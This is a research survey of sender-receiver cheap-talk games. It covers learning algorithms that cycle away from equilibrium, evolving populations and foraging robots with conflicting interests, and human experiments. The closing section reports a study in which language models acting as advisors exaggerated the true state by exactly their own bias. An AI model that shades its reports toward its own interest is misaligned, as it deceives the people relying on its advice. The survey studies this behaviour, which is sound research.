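Because the message might have been random, the receiver's answer lies between the reported state and the middle of the scale. With ε = 0.1, it answers the honest message for 0.05 with 0.095 and the message for 0 with 0.05, so a sender in state 0.05 does best by claiming that the state is 0. In every state up to 0.25, the sender likewise does better with the message one step lower, and at the top of the scale it does better with the message one step higher. States 0 and 0.05 now share a message. Once exploration fades, the receiver answers that message with 0.025, and the sender gains nothing in either state by sending a different one, so the two states continue to share it.

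On this grid, the sender gains from exaggerating only when ε exceeds about 0.053, far above its final value of 0.001 in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues attribute the grouping to the early games, when the high temperature makes the sender's choices almost random. When they lowered the temperature very slowly to a very low level, the sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

### The escalator

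With conflicting interests, the theorem applies to any bias b above 1/(2(K − 1)), which is half the gap between states. This limit is 0.025 with 21 states and 0.1 with six. Above it, full honesty is not an equilibrium, so some states must share a message. Unless the sender uses several messages for the same group of states, at least one message goes unused, and the receiver responds to it with the action 0.5. A sender whose state is near 0.5 − b does best when the action is close to 0.5.

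The six-state game with b = 0.14 and four messages, P to S, shows what happens next. The best equilibrium has groups of 1, 2 and 3 states and leaves S unused. For simplicity, suppose the sender switches in every state at once to whichever message currently works best, and the receiver then adjusts. Each cell gives the states in which the sender uses a message and the receiver's response to it.

| Step | P | Q | R | S |
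|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.2, 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 → 0.8 | unused → 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| 3 | unused → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 → 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4 → 0.3 |

In state 0.4 the sender wants 0.54, so it switches from Q to the unused message. The lowest states are now fully separated, and in each the sender can gain by using the message of the state above. In state 0.2 the sender wants 0.34, which is closer to the receiver's answer for 0.4 than to its answer for 0.2. In state 0 it wants 0.14 and takes the message that 0.2 has left. The sender now uses P only at random, so the receiver answers it with 0.5. Step 3 is the same as step 1 with different messages, so the cycle repeats.

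The movement continues even if the sender spreads a group of states over several messages. If the sender uses one of those messages slightly more in the group's higher states, the receiver responds to it with a higher action. The higher states gain more from this than the lower ones, so the difference grows. The argument applies at any bias, including those at which babbling is the only equilibrium, so if the theorem is right, this sender cannot settle even on babbling.

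Calvano and colleagues simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2 with 21 states, and all the runs ended in cycles. One or more groups of states at the top of the scale stayed fixed. Below a threshold, the sender kept switching to the messages of higher states, but at any given moment its messages nearly revealed the state. The receiver's answer to the message that the lowest state gave up drifted towards 0.5, and states near the middle then started using that message. Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator" pattern.

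### What the cycle pays

Because the receiver always picks the expected state, the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in a cycle, as it does in an equilibrium. More precise messages therefore reduce both expected losses by the same amount.

In the six-state example, the receiver loses 0.0167 in step 1, the same as in the best equilibrium, and 0.0133 in step 2. If the two steps alternate, its average loss is 0.015. Step 2 is not an equilibrium, because the sender would do better by changing its message in two states. But a slow learner takes time to change, and meanwhile the receiver benefits from the more precise code, as it could with a slow sender in the circle game.

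With 21 states, the best equilibria at the two simulated biases are as follows.

| Bias | Group sizes | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 7, 13 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 3, 18 | 0.058 | 0.098 |

Both agents did better than this at both biases, on average over 1,000 runs of 10 million games. The paper plots the gains as a share of the equilibrium loss. The sender could gain at most 71% of that loss at a bias of 0.1 and 59% at 0.2, because it would still lose b² even if the receiver had perfect information.

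Lowering the temperature more slowly helped when interests agreed, but when they conflicted it eventually made the cycle worse for the sender. A designer who does not know whether interests conflict therefore cannot assume the slowest schedule is best.

The theorem establishes only that learning doesn't settle. The evidence for the cycle's shape, its informativeness and the extra payoff comes entirely from simulations, which don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, but the simulations keep it at 0.05. The proof also requires τ/ε² to become very small, but it is 100 in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues say their simulations confirm the results for more general combinations of τ and ε.

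People also tend to communicate more than the best equilibrium allows. Condorelli and Furlan acknowledge this in the October 2024 version of their paper and conclude that simple learners fit the human data poorly, which reverses the comparison in their June revision. Cycling learners also communicate more than this equilibrium allows, but Calvano and colleagues have not yet run the behavioural experiments they are considering.

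### A resting place that the proof overlooks

The proof that no equilibrium is stable appears to have a gap. It includes the claim that every state must share its message with another state when b is above the limit, but state 0 has its own message in the equilibrium with groups of 1, 2 and 3.

In state 0 the sender can use all the spare messages. The receiver then answers each of them with roughly 0, which gives the sender no reason to use them in other states, and no spare message is left for the sender to adopt in states near the middle. Small disturbances correct themselves. If the sender uses one of these messages too rarely in state 0, random messages from other states make up a larger share of that message's uses, so the receiver's answer rises from 0 towards 0.5. At b = 0.14, a sender in state 0 wants an answer of 0.14, so the rise makes the message more attractive and the sender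 returns to it.

The paper's stability calculation leaves out the bias at this step. Without a bias, the sender in state 0 would dislike the higher answer and use the message even less, so the disturbance would grow. For groups of two or more states, the omission doesn't matter because the bias cancels out.

If this reasoning is right, the theorem needs an exception for equilibria in which the lowest state is alone in its group. The exception happens not to affect the simulated cases. With 21 states and b = 0.2, the lowest group always has at least two states. At b = 0.1, state 0 can be alone only if the sender is exactly indifferent between its own message and the next group's, and this learner would then use both messages and break the equilibrium. With six states, an equilibrium with state 0 alone exists at every bias between 0.1 and 0.3. A sender could therefore settle in the six-state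 game and cycle in the 21-state one, although even with six states it might fail to reach the equilibrium and start cycling, as in the example.

### Why two learners settled and one did not

The two studies use the same payoffs and almost the same sender, but they differ in several other ways.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns from reward, at the sender's rate | Knows the sender's strategy and replies best |
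| Answer to an unused message | Whatever it last learned | 0.5 |
| Exploration | Fades towards zero | Never ends |
| States | 6, with checks at 3 and 9 | 21 |
| Outcome under conflict | Usually an equilibrium | A cycle |

The exploration schedule is the most likely cause. In the two-learner study, when the sender stops using a message, neither agent's estimates for it change any more. For example, in the equilibrium with groups of 1, 2 and 3, the receiver might keep answering a spare message with 0. That answer is no better for the sender in any state than the answers it already gets, so the spare message can no longer draw the sender away from the equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan saw something similar when they gave the sender nine messages for six states, and the receiver's answers gave it no reason to return to the extra ones. Constant exploration keeps correcting such answers until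 they reach 0.5.

The theorem of Calvano and colleagues describes the game's long-run behavior at a fixed level of exploration, and then at small values of that level, so it doesn't cover exploration that fades during play. Condorelli and Furlan reduce exploration while the agents are still learning, so their agents can settle permanently on a code that they would abandon if they explored more.

The receiver's knowledge is the other main candidate. Calvano and colleagues show that their results also hold for a learning receiver, provided it learns much faster than the sender. But that receiver updates its answer to every message in every period, including messages that nobody has sent, whereas a table learner updates only its answer to the message it has just received. Calvano and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that a receiver slower than the sender would get less information,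 and that the cycles might then widen or collapse into babbling.

What the receiver knows can matter in games without messages too. In *AI in Action*, Waizmann (2025) studies a learning algorithm that a firm uses with a series of customers, each of whom chooses the best response. The algorithm learns the firm's optimal policy if customers can't see its past results, but it may not learn that policy if they can, and the firm then earns less. Waizmann rules out actions that reveal anything about the customers' own payoffs, so the result doesn't directly apply to cheap talk. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a fully informed receiver and a learning one lead to the same long-run outcome.

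### Runs that would separate the causes

The simplest test would add a constant 0.1% chance of a random message to Condorelli and Furlan's public code and change nothing else. A bias of 0.18 would suit this test. The best equilibrium then has groups of 2 and 4 states, which the receiver answers with 0.1 and 0.7. State 0 shares a group, so the exception doesn't apply. If exploration is the cause, the receiver should gradually learn to answer the spare messages with about 0.5. In state 0.2 the sender wants 0.38, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.1, so it would then leave its group. If the sender and receiver stay at the equilibrium, the receiver's knowledge is the better explanation.

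Such a run would need tens of millions of games and a different stopping rule. With six states and six messages, the sender would randomly try a given spare message in a given state only about once in 36,000 games. The original rule stops a run after 10,000 games with almost no change, so it could easily stop a pair that was about to change.

The opposite test would keep the receiver that knows the sender's strategy and let both τ and ε decay to zero. If the cycles stop, constant exploration was sustaining them. Repeating both tests with 6 and 21 states would show whether the grid also affects the cycles.

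It would be informative to test a few specific biases. At a bias of 0.4 with six states, babbling is the only equilibrium. The two learners settled on it, but a sender facing the fully informed receiver should keep changing its strategy. At 0.09 with 21 states, the equilibrium with groups of 1, 7 and 13 states gives the sender a strict preference in every state. If the exception is real, a sender that starts there, with state 0 spread over the spare messages, should stay. At 0.1, a sender with the same start should move away from it.

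## Signals that evolve in populations with mixed interests

Each agent in the experiments so far changed its own behaviour from game to game. A code can also spread through a population whose members never change their strategies, because those with successful strategies leave more copies of themselves. Philosophers and biologists have studied how signals evolve this way, in games with random payoffs and in robots that compete for food.

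### Strategies that spread by doing better than average

Game theorists usually describe this process with replicator dynamics. A population of senders plays against a population of receivers, and each member has a fixed strategy. If xᵢ is the share of senders that use strategy i, πᵢ is their average payoff against the current receivers, and π̄ is the average payoff of all senders, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

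The receivers change by the same rule. A strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the average and less common if it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference.

The equation also describes a simple kind of learning. Suppose a single agent picks option i with probability xᵢ and earns a reward r between 0 and 1. It then moves all its probabilities a fraction αr of the way towards the option it took. So xᵢ rises by αr(1 − xᵢ) after the agent takes option i and falls by αr·xᵢ after it takes another. The average change is αxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), which is the same rule. The main omission is exploration, since a strategy with a share of zero can never return.

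### Conflict without a bias

The bias in the Crawford–Sobel model requires actions that lie on a scale. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) compares games with arbitrary payoffs, in which "too high" and "too low" have no meaning, so it measures common interest with a score, C. Each game has three equally likely states, three messages and three actions. The actions form three pairs in each state, which gives nine comparisons, and C is the share of these in which the sender and receiver prefer the same action. At C = 1 they rank the actions identically in every state, and at C = 0 their rankings are reversed in every state.

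Skyrms's game, in which the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2, scores 7/9, or 0.78, because the players disagree only about which of actions 1 and 3 is better in state 1 and which of actions 2 and 3 is better in state 2.

The same count applies to the Crawford–Sobel model. In state θ, the two players rank a pair of actions differently if the midpoint between the actions lies between θ and θ + b. If the state and both actions are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and b is at most 1/2, this happens with probability b − 2b³/3. At b = 1/4 the players therefore agree on 76% of comparisons, almost as many as in Skyrms's game, yet babbling is the only equilibrium. The difference is that the Crawford–Sobel sender always wants to push the receiver in the same direction. In Skyrms's game, the sender prefers a different action in state 3 than in the other two states, so it has a reason to signal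 state 3 differently.

### A game with reversed preferences

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed this counterexample to the expectation that only babbling would occur at C = 0. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

The game has an equilibrium in which the sender uses message 1 in state 1, message 2 in state 3, and each with probability 1/2 in state 2. The receiver takes action 1 after message 1. After message 2, it takes action 2 with probability 2/3 and action 3 with probability 1/3.

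After message 1, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. Action 1 then earns the receiver 4.67 on average, compared with 4 for action 3 and 2 for action 2. The receiver would prefer action 3 if it were sure of state 1, but action 3 earns the receiver nothing in state 2. After message 2, all three actions earn 2 on average, so the receiver has no reason to change how it mixes them. The sender does better with message 1 in state 1 (5 compared with 4) and earns 2 from either message in the other states, so neither player can gain by switching.

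The receiver's actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58, but neither player benefits from the messages. Without them, the receiver would always choose action 1, and the players would earn the same averages of 3 and 3.33. The receiver could ignore the messages without earning less, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call such equilibria "very fragile". They also found less fragile equilibria at C = 0.

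The ranking does not capture a shared interest in state 1, where action 1 pays each player 5 and each of the other two actions pays one of them nothing. To account for this, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a stricter test. They added an imaginary action that pays each player its average payoff in that state, then compared the rankings again. Both players prefer action 1 to the imaginary action in state 1, so this game no longer scores zero. Another game scores zero on the stricter test and still has an informative equilibrium. They do not claim that this can happen in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total.

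### Thousands of random games

To see how typical these cases are, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez drew payoffs at random from 0 to 99 and generated 1,500 games at each of the ten possible values of C. A program then searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's actions carry information about the state. The program can miss equilibria, so its counts may be too low.

Few games at low C had such an equilibrium. The share rose steadily with C but did not reach 100% even at C = 1, because in about one in nine of those games the same action is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for messages.

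C was a poorer guide to how much information could pass in a particular game. The highest amount found at each level of C rose in steps and was already quite high at the lowest levels, while one game with a high C had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits. How much each player's preferences varied with the state also mattered. A receiver that wants nearly the same action in every state can ignore the sender. When the sender wanted nearly the same action in every state, informative equilibria were most common at middling values of C, where the players could compromise.

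An equilibrium may exist even if no population reaches it. In a follow-up paper, *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2016) simulated replicator dynamics in 1,500 random games at each value of C, with 1,000 random starting populations per game. After 1,000 time units, they averaged each population into a single strategy and counted a run as communicating if the actions carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the state.

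The share of communicating runs also rose steadily with C. Across the ten levels, it had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in 2013. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because two smoothly rising curves with ten points each will usually correlate strongly. At C = 0 the populations were not even reaching the equilibria. About ten thousand runs still carried information there, and none of them was approaching an informative equilibrium. (The paper gives the total as half a million, which would make this 2%. Its design implies 1.5 million, which would make it 0.7%.)

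### A population that circles an equilibrium

Most of these runs had entered a cycle. One of them came from this game, where C is again 0.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 7 | 5, 71 | 17, 66 |
| 2 | 0, 95 | 99, 1 | 62, 23 |
| 3 | 57, 26 | 15, 62 | 28, 48 |

Nearly all senders came to use message 2 in state 1 and message 1 in state 3, but they differed in which message they used in state 2. Receivers took action 3 after message 2 and were divided between actions 1 and 2 after message 1.

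When few senders use message 1 in state 2, the message is a strong sign of state 3, and receivers do best with action 2. Senders in state 2 then gain by switching to message 1, because action 2 gives them 99. As more of them switch, receivers risk getting 1 instead of 95, so they return to action 1, which gives senders in state 2 nothing. Those senders then switch back to message 2. The receivers' changes lag about three time units behind the senders', and the information in the receivers' actions varies between 0.67 and 0.69 bits.

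The population circles an equilibrium that can be calculated from the payoffs. Receivers are indifferent between actions 1 and 2 when 38% of senders use message 1 in state 2, and senders in state 2 are indifferent between the messages when 63% of receivers answer message 1 with action 2. At these proportions, the messages carry 0.68 bits. Unlike in the previous game, both sides gain from the equilibrium. Senders would earn 36.6 and receivers 47.5 on average, compared with 35.7 and 45.7 without messages. Senders and receivers can therefore have a small common interest even when the score is zero.

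Martínez and Godfrey-Smith explain the cycle partly as each side exploiting the other's latest behaviour. They also point to a more cooperative feature, that senders never use message 1 in state 1. Receivers can rely on this however the rest of the code shifts.

### Information in a zero-sum game

Elliott Wagner had already studied a harsher conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012). His payoffs resemble rock–paper–scissors. In a simple version, states and actions are numbered 1 to 3. The receiver wins a point from the sender if its action matches the state, loses a point if it picks the next number up (with 1 following 3), and draws otherwise.

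No equilibrium of this game has informative messages. As in any zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same expected payoff as babbling, which in this game is a draw. If some message made one state more likely than another, the receiver would have an action that wins on average after that message. It could draw on average after every other message by picking actions at random, so it would win on average overall, which contradicts the draw.

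Under replicator dynamics, however, a population that starts away from equilibrium never gets there. Each side has 27 possible strategies, because there are three options in each of three situations. Write xᵢ and yⱼ for the shares of the sender and receiver strategies, and π̄ for the senders' average payoff, so that the receivers' average payoff is −π̄. A mix of all 27 strategies in equal shares always draws, so the payoffs of the 27 strategies on either side add up to zero. Dividing the replicator equation by each share and adding up gives

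d/dt (Σ ln xᵢ + Σ ln yⱼ) = −27π̄ + 27π̄ = 0

The product of all 54 shares therefore never changes. It is largest when all strategies are equally common, so a population that starts with a smaller product can never reach that balanced mix. No strategy can die out, because the product would fall to zero. The same argument, applied to weighted versions of the product, rules out the other equilibria in which every strategy survives.

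The sender and receiver populations keep adapting to each other, and Wagner found that the resulting changes in their strategies can be chaotic. During these changes, each message is usually more likely in some states than in others. The messages never reveal the state perfectly, but they carry some information, even though messages carry none at any equilibrium of this game.

Neither side benefits from this information in the long run. The senders' part of the sum, Σ ln xᵢ, stays within fixed limits and changes at the rate −27π̄, so π̄ must average to zero over time, with each side's temporary gains offset by equal losses.

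### How much depends on the missing exploration

These results at the extreme of conflict are sensitive to mutation. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith repeated their simulations with 0.5% of each type's offspring mutating to another strategy. Communication still increased with C, but no run at C = 0 ended with signals that carried information. Mutation pulls the strategies' shares of the population towards equality, so in Wagner's game the product would no longer stay fixed and the cycles would probably die down.

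Some of the C = 0 runs without mutation were apparently chaotic. In one, senders were perfectly informative and receivers fully responsive about half of the time. This depended on strategies that almost vanished and then returned. When the researchers treated any strategy with a share below one in ten billion as extinct, perfect communication no longer appeared. Few real populations are large enough to contain such rare strategies.

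Random behaviour doesn't always stabilise a changing code. Constant exploration kept Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sender from staying at an equilibrium, although that sender shared much of its interest with the receiver. In games where the sender and receiver rank outcomes in opposite order, the only evidence for lasting communication comes from populations in which no agent ever experiments.

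### Robots that signal about food

Biologists have used evolving robots to study conflicts that are not specified in a payoff table. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed groups of ten simulated robots in a three-metre by three-metre arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and the robots could tell the two apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison.

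Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using it carried no direct penalty, but it could attract competitors, since only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food. The robots didn't learn during their lives. Each robot's 240-bit genome set the 30 connections of its neural network, and the networks were random at the start. In every generation, the researchers chose the best 20% as parents, then recombined and mutated their genomes. Each condition had 20 separate populations of 100 colonies, which evolved for 500 generations.

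Each colony had either ten identical copies or ten unrelated robots, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or all the robots from the best colonies to reproduce. Relatedness affects how far the robots' interests agree, as the reward weight λ does, because a robot that helps its copies also helps spread its own genome. Selecting whole colonies also aligns interests, because the members succeed or fail together.

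In three of the four conditions, colonies with working blue lights foraged better than colonies whose lights didn't work. In the fourth, where unrelated robots were selected as individuals, colonies with working lights foraged worse.

With identical robots and colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light, and 8 evolved to light up near the poison. In seven of those eight, the robots also avoided blue light. The food code scored 260 on average, compared with 197 for the poison code. Yet no population switched codes during the last 200 generations, because changing only the signals or only the responses would have ruined the code. Evolution could therefore get stuck at the worse of two informative codes even when interests were fully shared. In two of the other conditions, the robots signalled less reliably near the poison, and a few populations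 switched to the food code.

The unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations the others still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that early robots had lit up at random, and that blue light was then a useful sign of food because successful robots gathered there. Once the others had evolved to follow the light, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by lighting up elsewhere. Attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if receivers were slowly adjusting.

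This history also shows how a population can escape babbling. Robots crowded around the food, so their random lights gave information about its location before any robot had evolved to signal.

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Relatedness Influences Signal Reliability in Evolving Robots* (2011), found that signals were more reliable among more closely related robots. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes swarms by how closely an individual's interest matches the welfare of the group and of its relatives.

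### Why competing robots never went completely dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, returned to the unrelated robots selected as individuals and tested the suggested explanation. In one experiment, they made every robot light up at random half of the time. Although the robots could not control the light, it became more informative as they got better at finding food, and from the tenth generation on they were significantly attracted to it.

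In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The light's information about the food's location rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16, on a scale where 1 means robots always see the light in a predictable direction relative to the food. It then fell steeply until about generation 46, as robots evolved to light up less, especially near the food. But the information never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light for all 500 generations.

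A robot loses by lighting up near food only if others respond to the light, and they respond only if the light is informative. As selection suppressed signalling near food, the light became less informative and robots responded to it less, so selection against signalling there weakened. Eventually mutation produced new signallers as fast as selection removed them. Mitri and colleagues support this explanation with a correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the strength of selection against signalling near food, but the correlation was modest, averaging 0.13 and significant in 11 of 20 populations.

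If mutation maintains the remaining signals, less mutation should reduce them. In another set of runs, the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its earlier value from generation 250 onwards. Robots at the food lit up 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the information the lights carried did not fall significantly. With fewer mutations, the robots found food more reliably, so more of them gathered there, which made up for each robot lighting up less often.

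Unlike a message in the Crawford–Sobel model, a robot's light shows where the robot is. The robot can keep its light off, but it can't light up without revealing its position. To hide the food completely, robots at the food would have to stay dark, or enough robots elsewhere would have to light up to balance them. Equilibrium analysis of pure cheap talk therefore doesn't predict exactly zero information here, so the robots' messages are not a clean test of it.

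Robots in the final populations also differed widely in how often they lit up near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never did, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time. If all robots spent similar amounts of time near food, that 11.2% produced at least two fifths of the light there.

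## People and language models in the same games

The table learners and the robots had to build their codes from nothing, but people and language models (programs that learn to write by predicting large amounts of text) bring a shared language to a sender-receiver game. When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, both people and language models tend to reveal more than they would in any equilibrium.

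### Laboratory games with a bias

John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji ran the first laboratory test of the Crawford–Sobel predictions in 1995, according to the survey by Blume and colleagues. Their game had four states and four actions, and payoffs depended on a bias b. A message could name any run of neighbouring states, such as "2 or 3". Four senders and four receivers met in random pairs for twelve rounds.

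As theory predicts, messages carried more information, actions matched the state better and receivers earned more when the bias was smaller. The amounts fitted the theory less well. When the bias was small, the data were consistent with several equilibria, and when it was larger, they were consistent with none.

In 2006, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang used a game with five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and nine actions. The sender picked any set of states, and the receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set. A sender could therefore be precise by picking a single number or vague by picking all five. Information again fell as the bias grew. But at the largest bias, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the messages still carried some information about the state. When the message was 5, the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. The average state behind that message was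 3.25, compared with 5 over all states, so a receiver who noticed this had good reason to choose a low action.

In 2010, Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer ran a game with five states, five messages and five actions, using biases of 0, 1 and 2. These biases become 0, 0.25 and 0.5 when the states are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the standard model. In equilibrium, a sender with the middle bias can at best set the lowest state apart from the other four, and a sender with the largest bias can reveal nothing, but the players revealed more than this.

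The experimenters also tracked the senders' eyes. Senders looked too often at the payoffs for the true state, and the further they misstated that state, the more their pupils widened. Guilt could cause this, but so could the mental effort of deceiving.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the experiment with Taiwanese players and found over-communication again. The same players came closer to equilibrium in a simplified version with three states, so the difficulty of the game may affect how far players depart from equilibrium.

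Blume and colleagues conclude that people systematically over-communicate in games with one sender and one receiver. They name one exception, an experiment with a market for cheap-talk information, in which people communicated too little.

Revealing more did not always make players better off. Cai and Wang's players earned about what equilibrium predicts. In a 1999 experiment by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz, sellers knew the quality of an asset and could describe it to buyers in cheap talk. Theory predicts no trade in this market, with or without messages. Messages increased trade, mainly because sellers exaggerated and gullible buyers believed them, often bidding more than the asset was worth.

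### Lying aversion and limited reasoning

One explanation is that people dislike lying. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani added such a cost to the Crawford–Sobel model in 2007, and it grows with the distance between the message and the truth. A simple case shows how this can restore full communication. Suppose the sender reports m in state θ and pays k(m − θ)² for the lie on top of its usual loss. The receiver knows that senders add an amount d, so it subtracts d from every report. The sender then minimises

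(m − d − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)²

The sender's best report satisfies (m − d − θ − b) + k(m − θ) = 0. If the receiver correctly expects the sender to exaggerate by d, then m − θ = d, which gives d = b/k. Every sender exaggerates by the same amount, so the receiver subtracts it and learns the exact state. This requires a scale with no upper limit, because otherwise a sender in the highest state would have no room to exaggerate.

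The other explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In Cai and Wang's version, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender gives the best reply to the level-0 receiver, a level-1 receiver gives the best reply to the level-1 sender, and so on. In the Crawford–Sobel game, away from the ends of the scale, a level-1 sender reports θ + b. A level-1 receiver subtracts b from the report, so a level-2 sender reports θ + 2b.

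Cai and Wang could classify 75% of their players this way. Most of these senders were at level 1 or 2, and the receivers were mostly at level 2 or gave the best reply to what senders did. The theory also predicts that level-2 senders always say "9", which was by far the most common message.

Both explanations predict too much honesty, so we can't distinguish them by the size of the effect. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) therefore looked at the reasons behind the messages. In their main game, the state is blue or green with equal probability, and the sender can say "blue", "green" or "either blue or green". Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

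| State | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Green | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and always picks Z. But a sender that expects the receiver to take every message literally will say "blue" in the blue state, to get 80. In the green state, "green" would earn it 10, "blue" 30 and "either" 50, so it says "either". This sender never says anything false and reveals the state completely, even though it has no aversion to lying.

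The code stops working if the players think further. A receiver that works out the code answers "either" with Y, which leaves the green sender with 10. That sender can get 30 by saying "blue" instead. "Blue" then gives no information about the state, so Z becomes the receiver's best answer to it.

Lafky and colleagues put players in the same role into teams of two and had them exchange opinions on how to play, with incentives for honesty. These opinions revealed what the players expected the other side to do. Most senders gave the best reply to their own beliefs, but only a few of those beliefs matched the equilibrium.

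Two other findings are evidence against explaining the players' communication by motives such as honesty and kindness. The players did a task with no opponent, in which they reported private information to the experimenter. How truthful they were in this task did little to predict how truthful they were in the game. Players also knew whether each round counted towards their opponent's pay, and they communicated the same way in either case. The results held in a version without teams.

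This is good evidence for limited reasoning, although it comes from a game with one fixed level of conflict. In Daniel Wood's experiment, both honesty and limited reasoning could explain the behaviour, but he estimated that limited reasoning mattered more.

### What these accounts mean without a shared language

Neither explanation transfers directly to the table learners. A lie requires a message that has a meaning apart from how the sender uses it. If a learner has always sent its third symbol in both states 0.4 and 0.6, the symbol cannot be a false claim about either. A researcher could penalize the sender for using high-numbered symbols in low states, but that would in effect give the symbols meanings.

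Limited reasoning has the same problem, because it starts from a truthful sender and a trusting receiver. For agents without a language, the natural starting point is babbling, and further steps of reasoning don't lead out of it. So although the theory explains why people overcommunicate, it would predict too little communication among these agents.

Learning agents can still exploit trust built up under an earlier code, as in the circle game. The old code then serves the same function as literal meaning.

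People can also learn meanings from scratch, and much faster than the table learners. Blume and three colleagues tested this in 1998 with two states, two actions and the symbols A and B. Sender and receiver had the same payoffs, and players changed partners every round. In the first round, 48% of pairs matched the action to the state, which is no better than chance. By the twentieth round, 95% did. Condorelli and Furlan's learners needed hundreds of thousands of games, but they had to tell six states apart and, unlike the human players, had no record of what other senders had done. People were less likely to reach the informative equilibrium when it was unattractive to senders.

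In 2001 the same four researchers added conflicting rewards to the game. The messages were either meaningless symbols or numbers that recommended an action. People communicated in every version, though more clearly with the numbers. In the game with the most conflict, the messages still carried information after 40 rounds, although this behaviour was not part of any equilibrium. Some receivers kept following recommendations that were bad for them.

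The design may have made it easier to communicate with meaningless symbols, because all players first spent 20 rounds on a game in which their interests agreed, so the symbols could acquire meanings before the conflict began. Learning agents could be tested the same way, with identical rewards at first and a bias added later. If they kept communicating more than new pairs do at that bias, that would suggest the order of the games contributed to the human result.

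### Language models told their payoffs

A language model doesn't need the 20 friendly rounds, since its words already have meanings. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders in the standard Crawford–Sobel game. Four were ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The other four (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

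The researchers did not train the models on the game. Each prompt gave the bias, the sender's goal and the state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message. A neutral version only described the game, another instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stated that accurate and honest communication was important. Each model saw 200 states for every combination of prompt and bias, with no feedback between them.

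A program rather than a language model played the receiver. It learned to estimate the state from the recorded messages, and its estimate served as the action. The researchers sorted the states and estimates into 20 equal bins each and computed the mutual information between them. The table gives averages over seven models and the three prompts. Llama is missing because it broke the required format in 16.4% of its answers.

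| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models communicated less information as the bias grew, as people do, but still far more than the equilibrium level. Telling them to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

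The models reported the state θ plus the bias b instead of using intervals. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. A receiver that knows this can subtract b and recover the state.

The decline in the last column is smaller when measured by the receiver's payoff. At b = 0.12, the typical sender lost about 0.0019 more than b², and this excess is roughly the receiver's squared error. Babbling would leave a squared error of 0.083, so the messages removed about 98% of it, compared with 58% in the best equilibrium. The remaining error, before squaring, is about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is often enough to push an estimate into a neighbouring bin because each bin is only 0.05 wide.

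### Why the models added exactly the bias

A level-1 sender would report θ + b, because a receiver who takes the number literally will then choose the sender's preferred action. An aversion to lying could produce the same report with k = 1, but there is no reason for k to have that value in every model.

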